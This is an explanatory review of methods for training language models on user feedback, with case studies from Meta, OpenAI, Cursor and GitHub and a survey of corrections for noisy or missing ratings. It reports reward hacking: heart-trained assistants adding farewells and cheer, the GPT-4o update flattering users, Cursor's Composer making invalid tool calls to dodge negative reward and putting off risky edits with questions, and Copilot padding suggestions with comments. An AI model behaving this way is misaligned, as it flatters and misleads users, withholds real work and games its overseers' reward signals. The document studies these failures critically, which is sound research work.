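*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, by Kleine Buening and colleagues, describes a hindsight method that needs no new answers and no judge. Each token's learning signal, A_i, is its log-probability with the user's reply in the model's context minus its log-probability without the reply. The training step is the sum of A_i · ∇ log π(y_i | x, y_<i) over all tokens. Each token's gradient therefore has its own weight, whereas REINFORCE multiplies every token's gradient by the same reward.

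In the example of the user who wanted only YES or NO, the model answered "YES, water is wet." Suppose the comma's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.03 when the model is given the user's objection. The comma's signal is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3.0. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.7 to 0.9, its signal is about +0.25. Training therefore discourages the unnecessary explanation and slightly reinforces the correct answer, whereas a single thumbs-down would have counted against both.

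If the user's reply is unrelated to the answer, the probabilities should hardly change. In one example, a user asks for an email to a teammate, then asks for 27 times 4, and the signals are close to zero throughout the email. A dozen or so hand-picked examples can't show how often this works, but the method doesn't require classifying every message as praise, complaint or neither.

The researchers trained models on about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected because it contains feedback. They also trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of exchanges chosen at random from WildChat. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-8B and the smaller Qwen3-4B before and after training.

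| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, selected | Qwen3-8B, selected | Qwen3-8B, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (mathematics and code) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
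| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark with the selected exchanges. It improved less with random ones, and its score in mathematics and code fell by 0.6 points. Qwen3-4B lost 1.2 points in mathematics and code even with the selected exchanges, despite a large gain on AlpacaEval. The researchers suggest that smaller models are less able to interpret the replies. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, mostly made small gains.

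The largest gain, on AlpacaEval, is also the one most vulnerable to judge bias, because a model compares the answers and may rate one higher for its style. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as word limits, so its scores don't depend on a model's judgment. But it has only 541 requests, so a gain of 1.3 points means about seven more correct answers.

Copying the logged answers did not produce the gains. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate them halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9 and lowered its IFEval score to 73.2. At eBay, imitation produced almost all of the improvement because the old system encoded more information about product titles than the new one. The logged answers in this study came from older and often weaker models.

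Under idealised assumptions about users and the model, the researchers prove that their method implicitly maximises the reward of the user who replied. It will therefore also learn from a user who rewards misleading or unsafe answers. They warn that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

It also can't distinguish corrections from personal wishes. In another example, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and the signals discourage words such as "Hey" and "Quick". This is useful if the model serves only that user. In tests with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a model trained on 50 of the user's replies beat its original version more than 85% of the time. But if a company trains one model on everybody's replies, one person's taste can change the emails everyone else gets.

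### Splitting a reply by scope

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each user reply into separate points and decide how widely each should apply. Let V be the set of answers that fully satisfy the original request, and let V_c be the set of answers in V that also satisfy a point c in the user's reply.

- If V_c = V, every good answer has to satisfy c, so c is a general fix. Correcting a factual error is an example.
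- If V_c contains some but not all of V, c is a situational preference. An explanation can be perfectly good without the kitchen analogy that one user wanted.
- If c is vague, contradicts the request or asks for something unrelated, such as a poem, the system ignores it.

The model being trained does this sorting itself. In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of the points as fixes, 42.9% as preferences and 37.7% as content to ignore, so only about a fifth of the points should have changed how the model answers everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' figure of 47.9% is higher partly because they had already removed messages that weren't complaints.

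Fixes and preferences train separate parts of the system. The generalist, a first add-on to the model, learns the fixes by the hindsight method but is shown only the fixes, not the whole reply. A penalty keeps it otherwise close to the original model. The specialist, a second add-on, learns from past preferences. In use, it predicts from the request and the generalist's answer whether one of those preferences applies. If so, it suggests a refinement and the generalist rewrites the answer. Otherwise, the answer is kept.

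Li and colleagues first tested the method with feedback from simulated users. The table gives average scores on new requests.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Hindsight on whole replies | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| Fixes only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| Fixes and preferences | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Comparing hindsight on whole replies with training on fixes alone is the fairest test of sorting, because both methods answer in one pass. Sorting raised the score by 2.3 points for Qwen and 2.7 for Ministral. The full method raised it more, but that method also checks and rewrites its answers.

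Training with real conversations from WildChat raised Ministral's IFEval score by 3.8 points, 2.4 of which came from the specialist. Its AlpacaEval score rose by 2.5 points, and its knowledge score was practically unchanged. On new WildChat requests, a reward model scored Ministral's answers above the logged ones only about one percentage point more often than before training.

The specialist is useful only if it usually leaves answers alone. It changed 13% of the answers on IFEval and 12% on AlpacaEval. Without the training examples in which the right decision was to keep the answer, the IFEval score dropped from 69.7 to 57.6. The model scored 65.9 before any training, so applying users' preferences in the wrong places can do more harm than ignoring them. Teaching the fixes and preferences together, without a specialist, gave a score of 67.6.

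The gains from real conversations may also be smaller because the feedback is worse. Li and colleagues had another language model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it identified a problem. Feedback from simulated users met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users. After adjusting for differences in the kinds of task, the figures were 96.7% and 54.0%. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overestimate how much a model can learn from the replies in a real log.

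## Evidence from deployed products

A company with a live product can run an A/B test, which randomly gives users one of two or more versions of the product. This shows how users would have reacted to a different answer, which logs can't. If enough users take part, differences between people and their requests even out across versions, and the remaining difference in feedback comes from the version.

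An A/B test removes random error but not bias. With q for quality and b for bias, as before, the average difference in feedback between two versions is

Δf = Δq + Δb.

A version of a model that flatters users more can win a test without being better. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have all trained models on their users' feedback and described what went wrong.

### Hearts at Meta

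Users of Meta's assistant give a heart to about 0.1% of its messages. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a reward partly because they are linked to retention, meaning that a new user is still active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise in the thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same rise in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds. The comparison controlled for how many prompts people wrote on the first day and how often they generated images.

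The link between hearts and retention is weak. If 30% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds means that 31.6% stay. People who already like the assistant may be more likely both to give hearts and to return, so earning more hearts would not necessarily make more users stay. Han and colleagues considered hearts unambiguously positive, but they also found that users often give them to close a conversation warmly, and those hearts may be more a goodbye than a judgement of the answer.

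To turn hearts into a reward, the researchers collected a million messages, each with up to ten turns of conversation. They labelled a message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 otherwise, and raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% to provide enough positive examples. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict the label. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

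Labelling silence as 0 puts satisfied users who did nothing in the same class as dissatisfied ones. This mainly does harm when the share of satisfied users who give a heart, which *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) calls the action propensity, differs between kinds of answer. Suppose users like 90% of answers about tax and 60% of farewells, and give hearts to 0.1% of the tax answers they like and 0.5% of the farewells they like. Tax answers then receive hearts 0.09% of the time and farewells 0.30%, so the reward model learns to score farewells higher.

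The hearts also come from unrelated conversations, so a model can predict them partly by recognising the topic. To test whether unrelated examples are good enough, Han and colleagues randomly deleted one answer from each pair in a public dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs. However, random deletion makes good and bad labels equally likely for every topic, whereas real hearts are concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

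Before training on the predicted hearts, the researchers checked them against past A/B tests. They used the reward model to score ten models' answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each model's average score with the change in its live heart rate. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. None of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, so the test could not show whether the correlation would hold after such training. The test also did not measure answer quality. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals because users rarely give hearts to a refusal.

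Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both learned from annotators. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts in the A/B test.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
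| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unjustified refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

These rates amount to about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts per million prompts. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. It is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. The test assigned users to versions, and one user can give many hearts. The larger gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

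The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone, with more exclamation marks. Answer length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and one answered a greeting with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." At a weight of 0.3, the model repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart.

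The farewells are the most obvious reward hacking, but they explain little of the 28% gain in the heart rate. At a weight of 0.3, "bye" appeared in about 2% more of the responses. If each was twice as likely to earn a heart, the overall heart rate would rise by only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from the cheerful tone, which is harder to classify as an improvement or a hack.

Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of this score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. The helpfulness model learned from comparisons between answers, so the Boltzmann rule can convert a difference in score into a preference rate. A difference of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time, and a difference of 0.07 means about 52%. The loss at the higher weight is therefore modest for any one answer,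 but helpfulness fell while hearts rose.

### A more cautious approach at Meta

Another team at Meta decided against using predicted user reactions as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model's main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two answers. The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as hearts, thumbs up and whether a user wrote again within ten minutes.

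They found four problems with these predictions:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the final answer, so the model that predicted thumbs favoured long answers over questions.
- Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed widely between uses such as romantic role play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions from the type of conversation.
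- The predictions depended too much on the user's mood in earlier turns.

The team therefore used the predictions only to help select good answers for the model to imitate. This limits how far the model can exploit the predictions, since it can learn only from the candidate answers.

Rewards based on annotators' choices also caused problems. The reward model for user conversations scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. A reward model for internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day A/B test, version 12 barely changed the share of days on which people used the characters (+0.05%), and engagement among those who did use them fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis.

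This is overoptimisation in a live product. Nie and colleagues responded by keeping the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, and the next three versions again increased engagement. They had also changed the annotators' guidelines and the training data to reduce emojis, so the limit may not be the only cause of the recovery.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes chief executive Sam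 Altman admitting that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025). Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* gave more detail. The update had combined several changes, including changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down. OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

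Changes that are harmless separately can have this effect in combination. Suppose a flattering answer loses 0.10 in primary reward relative to a candid one but gains 0.20 in predicted thumbs, which have a weight of 0.4. The gain adds only 0.08 to the total reward, so the candid answer still scores higher. If memory then makes the flattery more personal and raises the gain in thumbs to 0.30, it adds 0.12 and the flattering answer scores higher. Without the reward for thumbs, the same change to memory would not have given the flattering answer the higher score. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI published neither its weights nor how it turned thumbs into reward.

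OpenAI's offline tests before the release generally looked good, but none of its tests for deciding on a release measured sycophancy. A small A/B test seemed to show that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

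The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery. OpenAI's tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the new reward also included the thumbs ratings. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated affirming advice higher, so a more flattering model would probably do well on such measures. Averages can also hide harm to a few susceptible users. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, assistants learned to target such users.

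OpenAI named several possible causes of the sycophancy but did not isolate the effect of any of them. It wrote that each change "may have played a part", that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without the reward based on thumbs ratings but otherwise identically, which would show how much that reward contributed. The findings of Nie and colleagues about thumbs and flattery make it more plausible that the reward contributed, but they come from a different product.

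After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems of personality, deception or reliability block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for some updates. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company was improving its measures of long-term usefulness and had changed how it uses feedback, but gave no details of that change.

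The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it considers a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People have more time to discover bad advice before they return than before they give a thumbs-up. But participants in the flattery experiments also said they were more likely to return to an adviser who took their side, so return visits may share some of the bias of thumbs-up ratings.

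### Training on accepted code

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day. Every suggestion it shows is either accepted or not, so missing feedback is a much smaller problem than it was for Meta's hearts.

In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company turns these reactions into reward. In their simplified example, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

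0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor releases new versions of its model throughout the day because the policy gradient requires user reactions to the current policy. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes software that other developers can use to try a similar approach, updating a coding model from accepted and rejected suggestions.

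The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790 and reject about 487 instead of 700. The benefit was mainly fewer interruptions, which was the stated aim.

Acceptance is still an imperfect proxy, because a programmer can accept code and delete it a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar feature in its Copilot assistant. The company originally optimised the feature to maximise acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. If programmers accept half of all one-line suggestions and 30% of ten-line ones, the short suggestions have the higher acceptance rate, but each long suggestion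 shown adds three lines on average, compared with half a line for each short one.

GitHub therefore began to optimise for other measures too, including the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. It reports a 20% increase in those characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. But an early version trained by reinforcement learning wrote overly long suggestions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments. Counting characters could encourage such padding, since people who keep a useful block of code may keep its comments too. GitHub does not say which part of the reward caused the padding.

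### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

Cursor applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results are not significantly worse.

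The short cycle keeps the feedback relevant to the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues also expect older data to increase the risk of optimising a behaviour past the point where it helps. Meta's experience supports using fresh data. In an A/B test by Nie and colleagues, training on prompts from conversations with the latest model rather than with earlier models raised engagement among active users by 10.6%.

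Cursor reported these changes from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time (latency) | −10.3% |

All the measures improved, but the company published no sample sizes, confidence intervals or starting rates. The measures may also affect one another. For example, people might have complained less because they waited less, even if the code was no better.

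The share of edits that users keep can also rise because the agent avoids difficult ones. Suppose users keep 90% of the edits for 60 easy tasks and 50% of the edits for 40 risky ones, or 74% overall. If the agent asks a question instead of editing in half of the risky tasks, the share rises to 80% (64 of 80 edits), even though users keep ten fewer edits.

Composer did learn something like this. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but the reward never gave it a reason to stop asking and start editing. According to Jackson and colleagues, the rate of editing would have fallen sharply if they had not changed the reward. Showing nothing, for a reward of 0, was a useful option for Tab because the programmer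 could keep typing. When someone has asked an agent to do a task, doing nothing is much worse for the user.

Another failure arose because Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files or running commands. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. For example, if the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, a valid attempt has an expected reward of 2p − 1, where p is the chance of success. A discarded attempt is worth 0, which is better whenever p is below one half.

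The policy gradient can produce broken calls without any plan to deceive, although Jackson and colleagues call them deliberate. Training lowers the probability of each valid attempt that fails, and because probabilities sum to one, other outputs become more probable, including broken calls that training never penalises. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

### Whether real users expose reward hacking

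Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will notice. They argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition, and each attempted hack reveals a flaw that developers can fix.

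This argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, which is most of the problem. Composer's reward did not do so in either of the two failures, and raising it made the agent worse. Cursor says it caught the excessive questions through monitoring, which still required someone to track the right statistic and recognise the change as a fault. It does not say that users' responses had revealed the excessive questions, or how it discovered the broken calls.

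The argument is stronger when users can check the result. Code that crashes produces an error message, which the programmer will probably paste into the next request. A security hole or a mistake in a rare case may stay hidden for months, and a programmer who reads only the agent's summary may keep the code. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so many such faults would be found too late to affect that reward. Kongsilp's simulated airline customers thanked the assistant for changes it had never made, which is an extreme case of the same problem.

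Real use has advantages over simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano warns that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment. Real users also react to faults that no designer thought to simulate. OpenAI recognised its model's sycophancy within two days of the full release, partly from user feedback, after its own tests had missed it. Yet users in an earlier A/B test had seemed to like the same model, so exposure to real users did not by itself reveal the problem.

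Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result rather than individual edits. This should help with faults that become visible when the work is complete, but it could make hidden faults harder to find if users review less of a larger change.

### When the reward is also the measure

When a company trains on a signal and measures success by the same signal, an A/B test can show that training increased it. This is useful because a reward model's score can rise while the live signal falls. In Meta's test, training on predicted hearts produced more real hearts. But the result cannot separate Δq from Δb, and a larger sample would only measure their sum more precisely.

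A poor result is more informative than a good one. If a model trained to earn hearts received fewer of them, the reward model or the training must have failed, whereas an increase may mean that the answers are better, more flattering or both. Reports of side effects, such as farewells or broken tool calls, are also fairly credible, since companies have little reason to invent them. But these reports don't show how common such failures are, because companies choose which ones to publish and may never notice others.

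Cursor's measures of quality probably overlap with its training rewards, although it has not published the full reward formula. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz, 2026), an account of how the company tests the software around its models, describes two measures. The "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's code that remains after fixed intervals. The other comes from a language model that reads users' replies, treating a move to the next feature as a strong sign of success and a pasted error message as a sign of failure. These measures closely resemble the first two rows of Composer's results. If the language model misreads polite complaints as satisfaction, using it for both training and testing would hide the mistake.

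A separate measure helps if its errors differ from those of the reward. For example, Meta's helpfulness score revealed a drawback that heart reactions did not. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes a benchmark built from the engineering team's real coding sessions, with known solutions for comparison. Cursor also tracks several measures of live use and checks whether they move together, because a grader can approve code that developers find worse to use. Agreement between measures is weaker evidence when they share a bias. For example, a chatbot that flatters users could raise thumbs-up ratings, preference scores and return visits together.

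*AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Daily reinforcement learning on clicks raised the click rate in a ten-day A/B test, which mostly shows that the training improved the metric it optimized. In a separate 30-day test, the whole system raised orders attributed to the suggestions by 10.31% and seven-day retention by 3.73%. Orders and retention are better evidence of usefulness than clicks, although some shoppers might have found the same products without the suggestions. Because this test evaluated the whole system, it doesn't show how much the daily training contributed.

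The way a measure is defined can distort a comparison even when users are randomly assigned. Meta's character team measured depth of engagement only among people who used the characters. Suppose 50 of 100 users in the control group each send 20 messages. In the test group, 50 similar users do the same, and the new version leads another ten to send five messages each. Average depth falls from 20 to 17.5 messages, although nobody wrote less and the total increased. The team also reported breadth of engagement, which makes this kind of shift easier to detect.

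Short tests also miss slow effects. Meta's character team measured engagement over a week, which may be too short for the novelty of a new style to wear off or for bad advice to cause harm. Longer tests would catch more of these effects, but Cursor can't test each model for a month when it replaces them every five hours. A company could instead keep a random group of users on an older version for several months and compare them with users on the current version to measure the combined effect of all the updates.

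Companies also optimise a model when they choose which version to release. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that these choices can make models better at retaining users, even if no training reward measures retention. Each choice has a limited effect because picking between two versions provides at most one bit of information, whereas reinforcement learning can use millions of reactions. The effect is more serious if training has already pushed one version towards the metric that decides the test, as OpenAI's reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have done.

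## Methods for correcting and limiting errors in user feedback

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor mostly fixed their rewards after something had gone wrong. Developers can also correct some errors before training and limit how much the remaining errors affect the policy. Every correction requires information that the feedback doesn't contain, such as how often users approve of bad answers or how often satisfied users stay silent.

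### Inverting known error rates

The simplest case is approval with random flips. If the developer knows the false-positive rate FP and the false-negative rate FN, they can replace each thumbs-up or thumbs-down with a number that is right on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, brought this idea to reinforcement learning from research on classifiers trained with wrong labels. If a good response should earn 1 and a bad one 0, the replacements are

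thumbs-up: (1 − FP) / J
thumbs-down: −FP / J,

where J = 1 − FP − FN, as before. With an FP of 0.10 and an FN of 0.20, a thumbs-up counts as 1.29 and a thumbs-down as −0.14. Good responses then earn 1 on average, because 80% of them get 1.29 and 20% get −0.14. Bad responses earn 0. For star ratings, the developer needs a table with the chance that each true level of quality produces each number of stars, and the correction inverts that table as a matrix.

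The corrected rewards have a larger variance. The gap between the two replacement values is 1/J, and Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples that grows with 1/J², which is about 2 when J is 0.7 and 100 when J is 0.1.

When the error rates were unknown, the researchers estimated them by having the system repeat the same action in the same situation and treating the most common reward as the true one. This method suits video games, but few answers from a chat assistant get more than one rating, and taking the most common rating won't reveal a mistake that most users make.

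In five Atari games with a 30% error rate, correction with estimated error rates raised the combined score by 81%. About 70% of that gain came from one game, Carnival. The score hardly changed in Phoenix and fell by about a third in Seaquest.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to language models in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group would cancel the correction completely, so they also rescaled by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation instead of the flawed rewards' standard deviation. This change matters most for problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. With the error rates above, flawed rewards shrink the learning signal to 70% of its proper size on a problem the model solves half the time, and to 36% on one it solves 95% of the time.

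To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems, altered the numbers in half of the correct answers, and counted how often a reward model misjudged the answers. Correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points in four tests on school mathematics, using a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. On programming problems, where the reward model approved 53% of the bad answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

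These gains are less certain than they appear. With ordinary GRPO, inverting the error rates without fixing the standard deviation should change nothing, yet accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. El Mansouri and colleagues take this as evidence that both parts are necessary. But if the inversion cancels out, the 3.7-point drop must come from chance or a software detail, and it is larger than the full correction's gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points.

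Without the division, a correction that uses a single pair of error rates just multiplies the learning signal by 1/J. Raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model would have the same effect. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes a related correction as effectively a change in learning rate. A developer who has already tuned these settings on the flawed feedback may therefore gain little from the correction.

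### Losses that tolerate flipped comparisons

Comparisons have a similar correction. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, by making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Let L(A, B) be its loss, the quantity that training reduces, when a user prefers A to B. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that a known share ε of the choices are random flips, and replace the loss with

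[(1 − ε) · L(A, B) − ε · L(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε).

The subtracted term cancels the average effect of the flips. The method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO on clean data, which is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. This factor is the earlier 1/J², because J is 1 − 2ε when both errors have rate ε.

One test of the method trained a small model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them flipped. On a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the corrected version scored 0.99, the same as training on clean data. The task must have been easy, since the corrected version did not need 25 times the data. In a dialogue test with an assumed flip rate of 10%, correction raised a Llama model's improvement in win rate over the starting model from 45.8% to 51.2%.

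Developers rarely know ε. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it on comparisons kept out of training, but if those come from the same users, they contain the same kinds of errors. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead trains against a range of preferences close to the observed ones.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid the need for a flip rate by changing the loss function. Let z be the amount by which the reward model scores the user's choice above the alternative. A loss ℓ is *symmetric* if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals the same constant K. With a share ε of flipped choices, the expected loss is

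(1 − ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(z) + εK.

The flips shrink the differences in loss between reward models but don't change which model has the lowest loss, as long as ε is below one half. The usual logistic loss lacks this property. If a reward model scores one answer 5 points higher and a user picks the other by mistake, the logistic loss is about 5, and it grows with the gap. A symmetric loss such as 1/(1 + e^z) can't exceed 1, so a few mistakes can't dominate training.

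In exchange, the method guarantees only that the reward model ranks answers correctly, not that it measures how much better one answer is than another. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct ranking is enough for the trained policy to improve on the original, but not enough to make it the best possible policy.

### Why uniform corrections fail on flattery

All these methods assume that the chance of an error doesn't depend on the response. Nishimori and colleagues allow the error rate to differ depending on which of the two answers is better, and give the example of an annotator who prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3's regardless of quality. But an annotator who always does this is wrong whenever GPT-3's answer is better, so the error rate in those cases exceeds the theorem's limit of one half.

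The earlier example of candid and flattering answers shows what happens when a developer ignores this dependence. Candid answers were right 80% of the time and earned 0.49 in approval, while flattering ones were right 60% of the time and earned 0.74. Across both styles, FP was 0.35 and J was 0.38. Inverting with these overall rates gives

candid: (0.49 − 0.35) / 0.38 = 0.37
flattering: (0.74 − 0.35) / 0.38 = 1.03.

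The correction widened the flattering answers' false lead from 0.25 to 0.66. Symmetric losses can't help either, because when users choose the worse answer more than half the time in some kinds of comparison, the data for those comparisons supports the wrong ranking.

### Missing ratings

Missing feedback requires a different correction. Suppose that 1,000 people receive an answer and 80% are satisfied. If 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users rate it, the developers receive 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, so only 44% of the ratings are positive.

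*Inverse-propensity weighting* divides each rating by the chance that a user with that opinion would have given it. The 16 thumbs up represent 16 / 0.02 = 800 users and the 20 thumbs down represent 20 / 0.10 = 200, which recovers the true approval rate of 80%. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applied this method to recommender systems, where users also choose what to rate.

The developer needs to know how the response rate depends on satisfaction, and can't learn this from the ratings alone. The developer would also expect the same 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down if only 44% of users were satisfied and every user had the same 3.6% chance of responding.

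In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tried to recover the share of satisfied users from simulated feedback in which users were up to ten times as likely to respond when dissatisfied. They sorted the requests in a public dataset into 18 topics and counted a user as satisfied if GPT-4 had scored the answer 7 or more out of 10.

| Method | Estimated share satisfied |
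|---|---|
| True share | 62% |
| Counting the ratings | 26% |
| Weighting by each topic's overall response rate | 38% |
| Estimating separate response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users | 30% |
| The same, with prior assumptions about those rates | 55% |

Weighting by topic corrects the mix of topics, but dissatisfied users remain overrepresented within each topic. Estimating separate rates fails because each topic has three unknowns and only two known numbers, the count of all ratings and the count of positive ratings.

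The last method assumed that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so. Its 95% interval was wide, from 38% to 72%, but it contained the true value in all 50 repetitions with new random users. This test favoured the method, because its assumptions were close to the values the researchers had used to simulate the users. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the method was off by 12.5 points, while simply counting the ratings was off by 2.5.

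Morandi and Viswanathan argue that a company can get these values directly from its feedback channel. The ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up is easy to calculate, but it depends on quality as well as response rates. In the example, the ratio is 1.25, although dissatisfied users are five times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

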